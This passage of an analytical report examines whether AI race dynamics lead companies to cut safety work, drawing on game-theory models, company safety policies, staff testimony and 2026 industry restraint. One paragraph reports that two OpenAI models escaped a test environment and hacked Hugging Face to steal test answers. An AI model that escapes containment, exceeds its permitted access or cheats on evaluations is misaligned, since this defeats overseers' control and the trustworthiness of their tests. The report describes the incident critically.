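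In later work, Han and colleagues found that punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off, because it also stops teams from taking worthwhile risks. They proposed letting teams choose whether to make a safety pledge and punishing only those that break their pledge. In their model of a short race, this produces good results at every level of risk.

### One developer's restraint or a common rule

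A common rule is a limit that binds every developer at once. Gan compares one with a race between three companies during a "takeoff period". It starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research:

| Scenario | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Disaster risk |
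|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the reward for arriving early so that racing companies choose to spend 50%. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule without a limit on delay lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

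The three companies in the model race for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Arriving earlier also improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, whereas a common rule slows all three equally and leaves their odds unchanged. The results also depend on how decisive a head start is. In the main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If each month of head start counts for half as much, companies spend about 8% on capability research, and the risk falls to 49%.

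One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The disaster risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by individual firms. They find that if one firm can convincingly promise to go slower and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Rivals also cut back in Gan's scenario, but not by enough. The common limit would need to be enforced, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

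Gan finds one other way to reach the coordinated pace, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would advance all of them equally, so each would have to weigh the full danger. Bostrom's worry about openness applies to the partial openness that happens in practice, which can narrow a leader's advantage without removing the prize for being first.

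Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (Gan lists xAI). Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

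The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. Gan tests a generous version, in which every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The disaster risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the companies also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Turning the accord's four steps into law would still leave each company free to race.

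Companies in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep to it, so the model leaves out the benefit Fudenberg and Koh see in outside evaluators. An auditor that told rivals how far a company's internal models had advanced could help them coordinate their pace. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so for now its auditors may learn about hidden progress without rivals learning of it.

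## What have AI companies done under competitive pressure?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several companies have competed openly to build the most capable AI models. A report of careless work at one of them supports the older theory, that close races lead developers to cut safety investment, only if competition from a close rival caused the carelessness. A company may also neglect safety because its managers doubt the danger, or because it has fallen behind and is taking risks to catch up.

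### Accounts of cutting safety

Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared but largely kept it from the public. In January 2023, the New York Times described a company presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google that spring, told the newspaper that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Competition clearly influenced Google, but the company was strong in research and late with products, so being behind could explain the change about as well as being in a close race.

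Most later testimony concerns OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led its team for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Fortune reported that the team never received close to that much, and Leike said the team had struggled to get enough for its research. This is good evidence that OpenAI did less safety research than it had planned, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because OpenAI would have wanted the same chips to serve ChatGPT's customers even if it had no rivals.

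Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, did blame a race. He told the New York Times that the company was recklessly trying to reach artificial general intelligence first. He also said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed that some of the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed them. Bing had a tiny share of the search market, so this too looks more like a risk taken by a company that was far behind.

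William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigor, and that the whole industry had reasons to hurry. He and Kokotajlo had signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, and 11 of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and asked the companies to protect employees who raise concerns. Their account helps explain why outsiders hear so little, but it doesn't show how much safety work any company was doing.

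Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave the account closest to the theories in this debate. He wrote in January 2025 that even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can "cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", and that this pushes everyone to speed up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a reckless developer that is behind also causes harm by making the leader less careful.

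According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's executives wanted to launch GPT-4o in May 2024 before Google's annual developer conference, and safety staff had nine days for their tests. OpenAI launched the model a day before the conference. It conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. This is probably the clearest public case of a close rival's schedule reducing the time available for particular tests.

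In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Its sources, eight people familiar with the process, blamed competition. One person who had six months to test GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

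OpenAI's reply is partly persuasive, since a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But automation mainly speeds up the search for known dangers, and people took two months to find the dangers in the GPT-4 example. The timing also fits the older theory, since OpenAI had a clear lead when it tested GPT-4 in 2022 and several close rivals by 2025. But by then it was also releasing models far more often, which would have shortened the tests anyway.

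The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. But OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Company safety policies are better evidence than testimony of how the closeness of a race affects developers, because some companies specify in them how a rival's position or conduct would change what they do.

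The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models with "High" capability, which could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability, which could open new ones. If another developer releases a model with either level of capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gave the same conditions.

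If every developer obeyed the last condition, none could undercut the others, but a single developer without such a rule could lead the rest to lower their safeguards to just above its own. Another part of the framework is looser. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose, and OpenAI does not have to announce that they have done so. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticize the framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

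OpenAI's clause applies when a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's policy refers directly to the size of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, though a footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The company removed the general commitment in February 2026, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

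Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, lists measures that the whole industry should take but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix says when Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | What the policy requires of Anthropic |
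|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
| A close competitor has weak protections | No required delay |

The last row follows from what the appendix omits. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it explained in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

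The first and last rows match Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a leader can be more cautious when the gap is wide. The middle row is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, in which evenly matched firms hold back as long as their rivals do. So the policy makes delay optional when a rival is both close and careless, not when it is merely close.

A small lead also gives a company little time. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and a model that it can't show to be safe. Anthropic's policy then requires a delay of at most two months, during which the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day. According to the post, Anthropic would probably try the cheapest fixes first.

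Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to drop the commitment reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet Anthropic writes in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected pressure, and the change doesn't show that it did less safety work. Many outside observers nonetheless think Anthropic broke its commitment, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

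### Why competition might raise safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, give three ordinary reasons for a company to make safe products: customers avoid products that harm them, courts make companies pay for damage, and regulators can punish carelessness. Each has a weakness with advanced AI, because customers may be unable to judge a model's safety, a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay, and regulators may lack the expertise to keep up.

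Where these incentives fall short, companies face a collective action problem. Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p. Being careful pays if

p × (both careful) + (1 − p) × (careful alone) > p × (careless alone) + (1 − p) × (both careless),

where each phrase in brackets stands for the company's payoff. Askell and colleagues' five factors that favor cooperation correspond to the parts of this inequality. Companies are likelier to cooperate if they trust each other (a high p), gain more from shared caution, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and suffer more if everyone is careless.

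Trusting a rival to be careful isn't always enough to make caution the better choice. Suppose a developer's payoff is 3 if both it and its rival are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 4 if only the rival is careful, and 1 if neither is. Being careless is then better by 1 however likely the rival is to be careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If something lowers the payoff from exploiting a careful rival from 4 to 2, being careful is better whenever the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. The closeness of the race isn't one of the five factors, but it affects them, because a developer that is careful alone loses more when a rival is near enough to take first place.

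In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company can also change what its rivals want. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market-like forces lead others to adopt them. One of those forces is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

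Safety policies are the best example of companies copying each other. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. But governments may deserve much of the credit. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to produce such frameworks. Governments may also deserve much of the credit for any spread of evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic adopted them voluntarily, and Amodei notes that the White House accord then advocated similar steps for the industry.

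Other practices have spread less well. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. It had wanted to avoid speeding up the field, but holding Claude back did less to prevent this once others had released similar systems. Companies also publish safety results at launch inconsistently. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before its safety documentation, and xAI, a late entrant trying to catch up, released Grok 4 that July without any.

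Companies can also copy each other's weaker safety policies. Williams and Freund worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that rivals will use Anthropic's weaker policy as a reason to weaken their own.

Amodei accepts that leading gives Anthropic more influence but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to better practices, and that this isn't worth it if the best practices are still inadequate. Amodei also says that a company that isn't ahead can influence others' practices in the same way, though less strongly. That weakens the safety argument for staying ahead.

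OpenAI went further in its 2018 Charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter leaves the details to individual agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This commits OpenAI in advance to the merger that Armstrong and colleagues recommend.

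The promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in 2025, and OpenAI has never announced acting on it. OpenAI's board asked Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, Reuters reported, but the board had just dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and was in a leadership crisis. Anthropic declined. The promise is easy to avoid because OpenAI decides which projects count as safety-conscious. It also applies only if another project is about to build AGI first. When two companies are level, each can expect to win, so the promise is weakest in the situation that worries Armstrong and colleagues most.

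### Restraint in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement warns that AI research may soon be automated and that progress could then become too fast for humans to control. It also says that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now.

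Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. It is strong evidence that people inside these companies believe competition prevents them from slowing down. But they would have reason to say so even if it were only partly true, since the claim moves responsibility from each company to the government.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI also shut down the unreleased prototype involved.

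OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, added a second reason for caution, which was that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* said the pause covered certain frontier training. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models, which uses about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

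OpenAI paused some work and accepted a substantial cost while it had close rivals. The pause doesn't fit a model in which developers choose their safety level only once, because OpenAI was responding to an alarming discovery. But the pause covered only part of its development and didn't stop a major launch soon afterwards. OpenAI was also under government pressure. Officials had delayed the full rollout of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two of its own models for several weeks.

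Five days after Astra's release, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of this. Axios reported that he thinks Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Coxon's complaint is that both companies are moving too fast for any safety work to keep up, which could be true even if both were spending more on safety than ever.

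*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can release those models safely. Some want to stop training new models, and some fear that executives will choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

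Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed a new model's release by six weeks because its safeguards against misuse weren't good enough (see also Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay goes beyond what Anthropic's policy requires, since the policy doesn't oblige it to delay when careless rivals are close.

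Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't necessarily slow the race. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, so an unreleased model can still speed up work on the next one. The limits on internal use affect the pace more. Amodei also plans to try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train its successors.

Critics doubt that companies want the limits they ask for. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. Bores has a stake in the argument because he sponsored New York's AI safety law and a political group that OpenAI's president helped fund has targeted him. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments don't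 yet require. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The charge fits Anthropic less well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists state laws the company supported in California, New York and Illinois, and asks for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. But Anthropic argues against pausing alone. According to Quartz, the company said in June that this would only change which developer leads, and that a credible slowdown needs several developers near the frontier to stop under conditions each can verify.

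In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state safety laws called on developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" among themselves immediately, without waiting for the federal government to act.

### Why closeness is hard to isolate

Public accounts from former employees are not a representative sample, because people who leave in protest speak out more than those who are satisfied. Until May 2024, OpenAI also had exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticized the company. The many complaints about OpenAI therefore don't show that companies with fewer complaints were safer. Staff also don't usually know what a rival is doing in private, so their reports are more reliable on whether managers felt pressure than on how close the race was.

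The major developers don't publish yearly figures for their safety spending. The two figures available for OpenAI are both 20%, but they measure different things, so comparing them wouldn't show whether its commitment to safety had risen or fallen. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its existing computing power for research on future systems. The 20% reported in 2026 is the extra cost of monitoring current systems.

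Other influences on safety work were changing at the same time as competition. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and a company growing that quickly can hire more safety staff each year while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety. Models also became more dangerous. OpenAI paused training after its models hacked another company, which GPT-4 could not have done in 2023. If greater danger makes companies more careful while closer competition makes them less careful, the total amount of safety work could rise or fall, and the change would be weak evidence about the effect of close competition.

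A better test would compare one company's safety work just before and just after a rival caught up, over a period too short for the company's models to become much more dangerous. The Chinese developer DeepSeek created an opportunity for such a test in January 2025, when it released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. The report of shorter testing at OpenAI came out within three months, but it compared recent testing with that of GPT-4, more than two years earlier.
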